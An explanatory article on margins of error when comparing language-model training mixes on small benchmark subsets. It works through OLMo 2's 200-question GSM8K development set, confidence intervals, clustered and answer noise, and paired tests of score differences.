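# Small development subsets and margins of error in comparisons of language-model training mixes

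## How training mixes are compared on a small set of questions

A training mix is the set of data sources, and their proportions, used to train a language model. Developers can rarely tell from the data alone which of several mixes will give the best model, so they train one model on each mix and compare the results. They test the models on the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and keep the mix whose model gets the most right. Often they use only a small part of the benchmark, called a development subset. A typical subset has 200 grade-school math problems, so one percentage point of accuracy is two questions. When two mixes come out a point or two apart, developers tend to call the gap "within the margin of error" without investigating further.

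"Margin of error" has an exact meaning in statistics, so a developer's claim about it can be checked. Checking requires the scores of the losing mixes, which most companies never publish, as well as the winner's. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how it built OLMo 2, a family of language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gives scores for many of the mixes the institute tried. The data, code and training logs are also public.

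### Training stages and training mixes

OLMo 2 went through the same broad stages as most current language models. Pretraining runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was pretrained on 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from web pages, and this stage used at least nine-tenths of the computation.

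Mid-training is a second, shorter stage of training on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Developers use it to fix particular weaknesses, such as mathematics in OLMo 2. During this stage the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, falls linearly to zero, which developers call annealing. Supervised fine-tuning comes later. Until then the model only continues text, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests by training it on pairs of a request and a good response.

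Each stage of training needs its own mix. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents a mix of n data sources as a list of nonnegative weights k = (k₁, …, kₙ) that add up to 1. The weight kᵢ is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from source i. Training on mix k produces a model with parameters θ(k), and the developer wants the k whose model makes the smallest error on held-out data. Nobody has a formula for θ(k), so the sure way to find out what a mix does is to train a model on it. Developers therefore compare mixes by comparing the models trained on them.

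Training a full-size model on every candidate mix costs too much. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, reports that training its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining and mid-training took 47 of those days. Repeating them for ten candidate mixes would take well over a year on the same machines.

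Developers reduce the computation needed to compare mixes in two ways. Some train much smaller models and assume that the mixes would rank in the same order with the large model. Others pretrain once, save the model, and restart from the saved copy (a checkpoint) with a different mix each time, so that they repeat only the short last stage. Developers can combine these methods, but with either one, the models they compare may differ very little. Ettinger and colleagues find it hard to distinguish score differences between small-scale models from benchmark noise.

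Many such comparisons are ablations, in which a series of runs changes one ingredient at a time and holds the rest fixed. If only the math data changed, the developer can attribute a change in the score to the math data. The number of runs grows quickly when there are several candidate sources and several proportions for each, and the developer has to score each one.

### GSM8K

For arithmetic reasoning, the score has usually come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), with about 7,500 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and they expected a bright middle-school student to solve all of them. In one example, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and divides them equally among 16 people,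 and the question is how many each person eats. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

A model writes out its working, and a script extracts the final number and marks only that as right or wrong, with no partial credit. Bad reasoning that reaches the correct number therefore counts as right. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right, so 57 correct out of 200 is 28.5%.

The answer key contains mistakes. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's researchers had contractors write the problems and other contractors solve them, and included a problem only if the two answers agreed. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems were still seriously faulty, and one of the three examples they print seems to be among these. In that problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, at which three people drink 3 sodas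 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 of the 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so a model that correctly answers 14 gets no credit.

A later check fits the estimate. *KisMATH* (2025) checked the answer key against the answers of OpenAI's o3 model on 1,000 random test questions and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain about four such questions.

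The strongest models have little left to gain on GSM8K. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists it among the older benchmarks that the field regards as saturated, with the remaining errors blamed on the answer key. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the top performers, but a saturated benchmark can still separate weaker models.

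GSM8K still separates small open models, especially base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares ten such models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their GSM8K scores range from 32.8 to 86.3. Even so, high scores have become much easier to reach. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuned GPT-3 models and guessed that reaching 80% would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters. One of the 7-billion-parameter models in *Olmo Hybrid* scores 80.9.

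### Where the 200-question sample came from

The Allen Institute was scoring models on 200 GSM8K questions before OLMo 2. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared public datasets for supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's family of pretrained models, separately on each of 12 datasets and on two mixes of them. They named the models trained on the larger mix Tülu. They scored all the models on a range of benchmarks, including GSM8K.

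Each GSM8K prompt contained eight solved examples, the model wrote out its reasoning, and the script took the last number in the response as the answer. To save time, Wang and colleagues used a random sample of 200 of the 1,319 test questions. They report that the sample gave "similar performance as the full-set evaluation", but they do not quantify "similar" in their description of the setup.

Each GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point because the models were tested on 200 questions. The LLaMA model scored 14.0% before fine-tuning and between 4.0% and 39.5% after training on a single dataset, with the highest score coming from a dataset of worked reasoning. The two mixes tied at 36.5%, or 73 correct answers each.

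Five of the eleven people who wrote the Tülu paper also co-wrote the OLMo 2 report. In that report, Walsh and colleagues again drew 200 test questions at random and called the sample GSM\*. They had planned to use GSM8K only to grade the finished model. But the pretrained model was poor at math, and they needed a measure of math ability to guide their work on improving it. They used the 200 questions for this and reserved the other 1,119 for the final report. They state that they never ran their models on the whole test set during development.

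One of the two reasons for using a small subset is to save computation, as in the Tülu work. This matters most when there are many models and each took little computation to train. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned dozens of models, and each had to write out its reasoning for every question, sometimes under more than one prompt format.

In mid-training, saving compute is a much weaker reason to evaluate on a small subset. Even if every answer reached the 512-token limit that Wang and colleagues set, the full GSM8K test would require generating about 675,000 tokens, while one of OLMo 2's mid-training runs trained on 50 billion.

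Using a small development subset left OLMo 2 with more unseen questions for testing. Developers who choose a mix because it does well on certain questions can no longer use those questions to measure how good the resulting model is, since the choice favoured whatever happened to suit them. Each question moved into the development subset improves the choice of mix but leaves fewer unseen questions for the test. Walsh and colleagues put 200 of the 1,319 questions in the development subset, GSM\*, and kept the other 1,119 unseen. GSM\* is by far the smallest of their development sets. The next smallest have 1,000 questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, has 14,042.

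### The mid-training mixes of OLMo 2

Walsh and colleagues first looked for a good general mix by testing seven, with one run each. They started every run from the same checkpoint, the 7-billion-parameter model after about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, and trained it on 50 billion more tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. The seven runs used 350 billion tokens in total, about 9% as many as pretraining.

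One of the mixes, PT Mix, was more of the pretraining data. It works as a control because any change it brings comes from annealing and extra training, not from new sources. The other six differ in how strictly they filter web pages and in what they add to them. FT7 is a filter that keeps the pages one quality classifier ranks in the top 7%. FW3 and FW2 are versions of a second filter, which rates pages from 0 to 5 for educational content and keeps those rated at least 3 and at least 2, respectively. "Ins" means instruction data, mostly questions and tasks with answers, and "Math" means collections of mathematical text.

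| Mix (one run of 50 billion tokens each) | Main contents | GSM\* (%) | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained checkpoint) | – | 28.5 | 57 |
| PT Mix | 95% unfiltered web pages, as in pretraining | 27.0 | 54 |
| Web FT7 | 57% filtered web, 20% code, reference texts | 24.5 | 49 |
| Web FT7-FW3 | 54% more strictly filtered web, 21% code, reference texts | 30.5 | 61 |
| Web FT7-FW2 | 58% filtered web, 19% code, reference texts | 28.5 | 57 |
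| Web FT7-FW2 + Ins | 76% filtered web, 10% instruction data | 46.0 | 92 |
| Web FT7-FW2 + Math | 62% filtered web, 26% math | 52.0 | 104 |
| Web FT7-FW2 + Math + Ins | 58% filtered web, 24% math, 7% instruction data | 46.5 | 93 |

The four mixes without the added math or instruction data scored between 49 and 61 correct answers, compared with 57 for the checkpoint before any mid-training. The other three scored between 92 and 104. In the lower group, PT Mix and Web FT7-FW2 differ by 1.5 points, or three questions. Walsh and colleagues call this difference "within margin of error".

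The mixes differ in more ways than their names suggest, so the series is not a clean ablation. The "+ Math" mix adds math to Web FT7-FW2 but also drops the books, the arXiv papers and nearly all of the code, which had been 19% of the tokens. The "+ Ins" mix drops the same sources and the web math. Four of the mixes, not including "+ Ins", also contain GSM8K training problems, which make up 0.003% of the tokens.

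Walsh and colleagues also scored every run on an average over multiple-choice benchmarks, an average over benchmarks with free-form answers, and MMLU. These scores changed much less. MMLU, for example, was 59.8% before mid-training and between 61.8% and 63.1% afterward for all seven mixes.

### The microanneals

Having found that math data raised the math score, the team wanted to know which math data to use. A full run for each source would have cost 50 billion tokens a time. They used what they call microanneals instead, which are short runs that each test one source or a small group of sources. The recipe has three steps:

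1. Pick the math source to test.
2. Add roughly the same amount of general web text.
3. Train the pretrained checkpoint on this blend as if it were a full mid-training run, with the learning rate falling to zero over the shorter length.

The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full runs would use. The published table covers three experiments and seven distinct runs. All start from the checkpoint that scored 28.5% on GSM\*.

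| Microanneal | What it tests | Tokens in the run | GSM\* (%) | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math 35/65 (also listed as "1x Math") | about 200 million tokens of math, 65% web text | 0.58 billion | 63.5 | 127 |
| Math 10/90 | the same math, 88% web text | 1.72 billion | 61.0 | 122 |
| 2x Math | the same math, repeated twice | 0.80 billion | 66.0 | 132 |
| 4x Math | the same math, repeated four times | 1.57 billion | 65.0 | 130 |
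| TinyGSM-Inline | synthetic problems with answers as computer code | 3.17 billion | 25.0 | 50 |
| TinyGSM-MIND | synthetic problems rewritten in ordinary language | 6.40 billion | 65.5 | 131 |
| 2x TinyGSM-MIND | the same rewritten problems, repeated twice | 12.6 billion | 70.0 | 140 |

The first experiment varied the share of math in the blend by keeping the math the same and changing the amount of web text. The 10/90 run had about four times as much web text. The second experiment repeated the same math, with the single-copy run from the first experiment as its starting point. Walsh and colleagues give that run's score as 61 at one point in their discussion, but their table lists it as 63.5 both times.

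The math data in these two experiments came from five sources, several of which directly target GSM8K. One is the benchmark's own training set, and another includes 7,924 copies of those training problems with the numbers changed, plus plain arithmetic drills. The training problems are the same kind as the test problems and come from the same writers, but none of the data is the test set itself.

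The third experiment used TinyGSM, a collection of 11 million synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K whose answers are short Python programs. In the Inline version, each line of code has a note giving the value it computes. For the MIND version, a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote the annotated programs as prose, in the voice of someone working through the problem. The Inline run got 50 questions right and the MIND run got 131. The MIND run also had twice as many tokens.

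As in the first round, the team tracked MMLU to make sure the math had not reduced general knowledge. The MMLU score rose in all seven runs, from 59.8% to between 60.1% and 62.1%.

The rewritten TinyGSM problems supplied 6.5 billion of the 10.7 billion math tokens that Walsh and colleagues collected for the final mid-training data, which does not include the Inline version. The 50-billion-token mix used to finish training the 7-billion-parameter model was about a fifth math and nearly half filtered web pages.

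## The margin of error of a single benchmark score

Before mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got 57 of the 200 GSM\* questions right, a score of 28.5%. On another 200 random questions from GSM8K, the same model would probably have got a few more or a few fewer right. The margin of error measures how much the score is likely to vary with the choice of questions.

### The standard error

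Suppose a model would get a share p of all questions of some kind right. Draw one question at random and record 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not. The average of such records is p. Their variance is the average squared distance from p. With probability p the record is 1, which lies 1 − p away, and with probability 1 − p it is 0, which lies p away, so

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

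The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of correct answers among n questions has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n turns it into a score and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The true accuracy p is unknown, so in practice we substitute the observed score. For a score of 28.5% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.285 × 0.715 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

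When n is large, scores from repeated draws follow a bell curve centred on p (the central limit theorem), and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × 3.2 = 6.3 points, or 12 to 13 questions either side of the 57 answered correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 22.2% to 34.8%. If a developer drew many samples of 200 questions and built an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain p.

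| Score | Margin on 200 questions | Margin on 1,119 questions | Margin on 1,319 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.5% | 6.3 points | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 50.0% | 6.9 points | 2.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 63.5% | 6.7 points | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |

The margin is widest at a score of 50% and changes little over the middle of the range. All the GSM\* scores from OLMo 2's seven general mixes and its published microanneals have margins of about 6 to 7 points. The number of questions affects the margin more than the score does. The margin shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many questions. A margin of one point at a score of 28.5% would take about 7,800 questions, nearly six times the size of the GSM8K test set.

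When answers are scored right or wrong, anyone can calculate the margin of error from the score and the number of questions, without access to the model. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, does this for nine models using MMLU scores from a report by Meta. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the margin for a score of 60% is only 0.8 points.

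### What the score is an estimate of

The formula applies to draws from an unlimited supply of questions, but GSM\* was drawn without repeats from a set of 1,319. If the aim is to estimate the model's score on those 1,319 questions, the sample already includes 15% of them, and sampling error comes only from the rest. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the full set and n is the size of the sample. Here the factor is √(1,119/1,318) = 0.92, which reduces the margin by about 8%, from 6.3 points to 5.8. When n equals N, the factor is zero because no questions are left out.

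*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model evaluation written at Anthropic, instead treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" and defines the skill to measure as the model's average score over that population. Under this definition no correction applies, so the margin on 200 questions stays at 6.3 points, and even a score on the full test has a margin of 2.4 points.

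Miller's target is better for choosing a training mix, since the developer wants a model that can do arithmetic word problems and has no special interest in these 1,319. Sida Wang (2025) gives the exceptions in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Someone who wants a model to memorise the published questions of a driving test, or to solve one particular open problem, can ignore the randomness in which questions were sampled, because no other questions matter.

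The super-population is an idealisation, though. For GSM8K, the closest thing to a population is the problems that OpenAI's contractors would have written if they had continued. A margin of error for GSM\* does not account for differences between their problems and the arithmetic that users ask a model to do.

The GSM\* score can also serve as a forecast of the score on the 1,119 questions that the OLMo 2 team held back. The two sets share no questions, so luck affects both scores, and the margin for general skill is multiplied by √(1 + 200/1,119) = 1.09. For the same 57 correct answers, the margin is 5.8 points for the full-test score, 6.3 for general skill, and 6.8 for the held-back score.

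### A check against OLMo 2's held-back questions

The OLMo 2 report allows a test of that forecast. Walsh and colleagues list the pretrained 7-billion-parameter checkpoint at 28.5 on GSM\* in one table and at 24.1 on GSM8K in a table of final results, a gap of 4.4 points. Both tables put its MMLU score at 59.8, which suggests that they describe the same checkpoint.

How surprising the 4.4-point gap is depends on which questions the 24.1 score covers, and the report is inconsistent about this. According to a footnote, final GSM8K scores cover only the 1,119 held-back questions, but an appendix table lists 1,319 for GSM8K. If the footnote is right, the two scores come from separate samples with standard errors of 3.2 and 1.3 points. Their variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(3.2² + 1.3²) = 3.4 points, and the gap is about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap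 at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

If the appendix is right, GSM\* is part of the larger set, and the finite-population correction applies. The standard error is then 2.8 points and the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Neither figure is much reason to look for another cause.

Both calculations assume that Walsh and colleagues prompted the model and marked its answers in the same way each time. Their appendix describes one set-up for GSM8K, with eight solved examples in the prompt, written-out reasoning, and credit only for an exact match with the right answer. It gives no separate set-up for GSM\*, so the two very probably match, although they do not state this.

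### Scores near 0 or 100 and very small samples

The simple formula works well for a score of 28.5% but badly for scores near 0% or 100%. In the Tülu experiments, the lowest score on the 200-question sample was 4.0%, or 8 correct answers. The formula gives a margin of 2.7 points and an interval from 1.3% to 6.7%. The interval excludes a true score of 7%, even though that score fits the data. A model with a true score of 7% has a standard error of 1.8 points on 200 questions, so a result of 4% would be only 1.7 standard errors below its true score, which is within ordinary chance variation.

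The fault lies in using the observed score to work out the standard error. Near zero, a score that is too low by chance also makes the standard error too small. The interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids this by computing the standard error afresh for every candidate value of p, and keeping the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed score. The ends of the interval have a closed form. With z = 1.96 and an observed score s, they are

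(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 8 correct answers out of 200, Wilson's interval is 2.0% to 7.7%. It extends further above the 4% score than below it, as it should, because a score cannot fall below zero. With no correct answers, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that 200 failures prove the model can never succeed. Wilson's interval in that case is 0% to 1.9%.

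Very small samples cause similar problems at any score. For 8 correct answers out of 10, the simple interval runs from 55% to 105%, and Wilson's runs from 49% to 94%. The choice hardly matters for a score of 28.5% on 200 questions, where Wilson's interval is 22.7% to 35.1%, about half a point higher than the simple one. Chandrahas includes both Wilson's interval and the Clopper–Pearson interval in the library. The latter uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve and is usually somewhat wider. Both still assume that the questions are independent.

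### Fractional scores and related questions

Some benchmarks give partial credit. In OLMo 2's tests of reading comprehension, for instance, an answer that partly matches the expected one earns a fraction of a point. Then p(1 − p) is too large. If every answer earned exactly half a point, the score would be 50% with no variation at all, yet the formula would give the same standard error as for coin flips. The remedy is to compute the variance from the individual question scores sᵢ and their mean s̄:

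SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n ).

When answers are marked right or wrong, this gives almost exactly the same result as the simple formula. With partial credit it gives a smaller result, because marks of only 0 and 1 have the largest possible spread for a given average.

Miller found this mistake in the report on Llama 3, a later generation of Meta's LLaMA models. Miller praises the report as one of the few that include confidence intervals, but it uses the right-or-wrong formula for all scores, including fractional ones, which makes the intervals for fractional scores too wide.

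For the reading-comprehension benchmarks Miller's complaint about Llama 3 runs the other way: the intervals are probably too narrow. These benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of them wrong together. The questions are then not independent draws, and 9,622 of them hold less information than 9,622 separate ones would. Clustered standard errors, which Miller takes over from the social sciences, deal with this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

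SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in the same group.

If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the products of their deviations from the mean score tend to be positive, and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, these products average out to about zero, which leaves the ordinary standard error. If the model always gets either all or none of a group's questions right, the group counts as one question.

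Miller computed both versions on the results of Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (math word problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions estimate a score about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones would.

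Even the clustered error is unreliable when there are only a few groups. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), it is then too small on average, and many benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources.

This affects GSM8K less, because each problem is self-contained. Some problems may still be related, since a contractor who wrote many of them may have reused the same few patterns, but GSM8K has nothing like DROP's sixteen or so questions per passage.

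### Question noise and answer noise

Besides the luck of which questions the developer drew, a score depends on randomness in the model's answers. A language model usually samples each next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Miller separates the two by writing the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over endless attempts, and εᵢ is the chance deviation on this attempt, with variance σᵢ². The variance of the whole score then splits into two parts:

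variance of the score = (Var(x) + average of σᵢ²) / n.

Question noise comes from Var(x), which is large when some questions are much easier for the model than others. Answer noise comes from the average of σᵢ². For right-or-wrong marks, these two variances add up to p(1 − p), so the simple formula already includes both, and adding a further term for the randomness of the answers would count it twice.

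In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the average σᵢ² is 1/6, which add up to 1/4, the value of p(1 − p) at a score of 50%. Two-thirds of the variance therefore comes from randomness in the model's answers. The developer can reduce this answer variance by asking each question K times and averaging the scores, which divides it by K and leaves the question variance unchanged. On 200 questions, the example gives these results.

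| Answers per question (K) | Total answers | Variance relative to K = 1 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.00 | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 400 | 0.67 | 5.7 points |
| 4 | 800 | 0.50 | 4.9 points |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0.44 | 4.6 points |
| No limit | – | 0.33 | 4.0 points |

A second answer to each question reduces the margin most, and there is little left to gain after four or six. No number of repeats gets the margin below 4.0 points, because the 200 questions stay the same. Spreading 800 answers over 800 different questions would give a margin of 3.5 points, compared with 4.9 for four answers to each of the 200. Repeats make most sense when fresh questions are scarce, or when the developer wants to keep them unseen, as Walsh and colleagues did. How much repeats would have helped on GSM\* depends on how much of its variance is answer noise, which cannot be determined from one published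 score per model.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent results. With four answers to each of 200 questions, putting n = 800 into the simple formula would give a margin of 3.5 points when the true margin is 4.9. The safe method is to average the answers to each question and then compute the standard error over the 200 averages. Treating each question's answers as a group, as with passages, also works.

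Another way to deal with answer noise is greedy decoding, which sets the sampling temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most probable next token. In principle, the model then gives the same answer every time, but its score is exact only for the questions tested. Wang gives the example of a model that always answers the same way and gets half of all possible questions right. Its score would not change if it were rerun on the same 100 questions, but it would typically shift by about five points on a new set of 100.

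Greedy decoding can turn answer noise into question noise, as Miller shows with true-or-false questions. The earlier model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Under greedy decoding, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and wrong otherwise. The answer variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The margin on 200 questions is still 6.9 points, and repeating the questions can no longer lower it.

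Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the model's chances of answering correctly vary from one-third to 1, it scores 66.7% on average with ordinary sampling and 75% with greedy decoding. Miller therefore advises developers not to change the temperature unless they want to study the model at the new setting. On multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, they can remove answer noise without shifting the average by using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score. This doesn't work for GSM8K, which requires a written solution.

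Some published intervals cover only answer noise. The intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents, are based on how much a model's results vary when it attempts the same tasks again. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated them to allow for the choice of tasks and of harness, the software through which a model acts. Under the published intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard looked distinct, but the recalculated intervals overlapped for all 16. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

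### Errors from the prompt and the grader

A score also depends on the wording of the prompt and, where another language model marks the answers, on which model does the marking. Messing calls the sum of all these errors "total evaluation error". The usual standard error divides everything by the number of questions, but with a single prompt and a single judge, every question shares whatever bias those two happen to have. More questions do not average it out. If the developer uses V prompts and J judges, the variance is roughly

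question variance / n + prompt variance / V + judge variance / J,

and only the first term shrinks as n grows.

The usual standard error formula leaves out variation from prompt wording, which matters more on larger benchmarks. Suppose that rewording the prompt typically moves a GSM8K score of 28.5% by 2 points. On 200 questions, the true standard error would be 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 from the formula. On 1,319 questions, it would be 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 from the formula.

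Messing shows the effect on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model responses. Three language models judged the matches, each with five versions of the prompt, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the reference value. The 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt contained this value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. In two other applications, to safety and to ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

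These percentages come from pipelines that use a language model as judge, and they do not apply to GSM\*, where a script compares numbers. Messing's analysis of MMLU is a closer comparison because MMLU also needs no judge. In that analysis, the choice of questions contributed most to the margin of error, and reasonable rewordings of the prompt contributed little.

However, Messing had left out one other prompt version, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it ended before the model had given an answer, and marking those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. GSM8K scores carry the same risk, because a base model may not put its final number where the scoring script reads it.

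## The margin of error of the difference between two mixes

The two best of OLMo 2's seven general mixes on GSM\* were Web FT7-FW2 + Math, with 104 of the 200 questions right (52.0%), and Web FT7-FW2 + Math + Ins, with 93 right (46.5%). The OLMo 2 team took the first to be slightly better at math, and this encouraged them to look for better math data. The gap of 11 questions, or 5.5 points, is smaller than each score's margin of error of 6.9 points, but the gap has its own margin of error.

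The 6.9-point margin is how far one model's score may be from its true accuracy. The difference between two models' scores has its own margin, which can be larger or smaller than 6.9 points depending on how often the two models get the same questions right.

### Scores on separate questions

Suppose that the developer had tested the two models on two separate random samples of 200 questions. The variances of the two scores would then add up, as they do for GSM\* and the held-back questions:

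SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Each mix's score has a standard error of 3.53 points, so the unpaired standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(3.53² + 3.53²) = 4.99 points, and its margin of error is 9.8 points. When two scores are about equally uncertain, as here, the margin of the gap is √2, or about 1.4, times the margin of one score.

The gap of 5.5 points is 1.1 standard errors. If the two mixes were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 27% of the time. This probability is the p-value. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if its p-value is below 0.05, which for a bell curve means more than 1.96 standard errors.

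When two models are tested on separate questions, a developer who compares the gap between their scores with the margin of error of a single score will too often conclude that the models differ. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, explains that when two independent studies measure the same quantity with equal precision, the 95% interval from the first contains the estimate from the second only 83% of the time. The scores of two equally good mixes would therefore differ by more than one margin of error about one time in six.

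### Overlapping intervals

Another common habit is to draw a confidence interval around each score and call the models equal if the intervals overlap. This errs in the opposite direction because it is too strict. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds twice the margin of one score, or 13.8 points for the two mixes. The unpaired test requires only 9.8 points, so a gap between 9.8 and 13.8 points is significant even though the intervals overlap.

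In OLMo 2, the + Math mix scored 52.0% (interval 45.1% to 58.9%), and the Math 35/65 microanneal scored 63.5% (interval 56.8% to 70.2%). The intervals overlap by about two points, but the 11.5-point gap is 2.3 unpaired standard errors, with a p-value of 0.02.

The same thing happens when the intervals differ in width. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of two intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap even though the p-value for the difference is 0.03. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the overlap rule among several habitual misuses of confidence intervals in those two fields.

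*Contrasting Diversity Values* used simulation to measure how strict the rule is. In one set of 10,000 trials with no true difference, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the rule would have produced a false alarm in about 1 trial in 200 instead of 1 in 20. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching a 5% test in almost all the scenarios. This is due to the same factor of √2, since an 84% interval reaches about 1.4 standard errors either side of the score, which is 1.96 divided by √2.

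Two shortcuts work for independent samples. If the 95% intervals do not overlap, the gap is significant, and if one interval contains the other score, it is not. The interval around 52.0% contains 46.5%, so the gap between the two mixes would not be significant if the models had been tested on separate questions. However, the OLMo 2 team tested both models on the same 200 questions, so the second shortcut does not hold.

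### Scores on the same questions

If GSM\* happens to contain many easy problems, both mixes score higher and the gap between them hardly changes. Sida Wang compares this to exams. A student who got 60% on last year's exam may have had easier questions than one who got 50% on this year's, but if both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the difference.

The paired standard error takes the shared questions into account:

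SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' marks across the questions. It is 1 if they get the same questions right, and 0 if knowing one model's result on a question does not help predict the other's. At ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the unpaired one. For the two mixes, the margin of the gap is 9.8 points at a correlation of 0, 6.9 points at 0.5 and 4.9 points at 0.75. Comparing the gap with the 6.9-point margin of one score is therefore correct only if the correlation is about 0.5.

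Miller shows that the correlation arises because two models tend to agree on which questions are hard, so their average scores rise and fall together from question to question. Their answer noise is unrelated, because each model samples its own answers. Pairing therefore cancels part of the question noise but none of either model's answer noise.

Miller expects the correlation to be positive even between unrelated models, so the gain in precision comes without extra data. In one worked example with an assumed correlation of 0.5, Miller mistakenly gives the reduction in variance as one-third. The formula gives one-half, because the variance falls from 1/6 to 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12.

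### Discordant questions

When answers are only right or wrong, two counts can be used instead of the correlation. Let b be the number of questions that the + Math model gets right and the + Math + Ins model gets wrong, and let c be the number with the reverse result. These b + c questions are called discordant.

Give each question a difference of +1 if it belongs to b, −1 if it belongs to c, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is (b − c)/n, which is the gap. The average of the squared differences is (b + c)/n, since both +1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by n and taking the root gives

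SE(A − B) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The margin of error depends on the number of questions that only one of the two models solves, b + c, and on how unevenly those questions are split between the models. The number that both solve and the number that neither solves do not appear in the formula.

The OLMo 2 report gives only the scores, so b − c is known to be 11 but b + c is unknown. The sum could be as low as 11, if the + Math model solved every question the other model solved and 11 more. It would be about 100 if the two models' successes were unrelated.

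| Discordant questions | Split (b to c) | Paired margin | p-value (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 to 0 | 3.2 points | 0.001 |
| 25 | 18 to 7 | 4.8 points | 0.043 |
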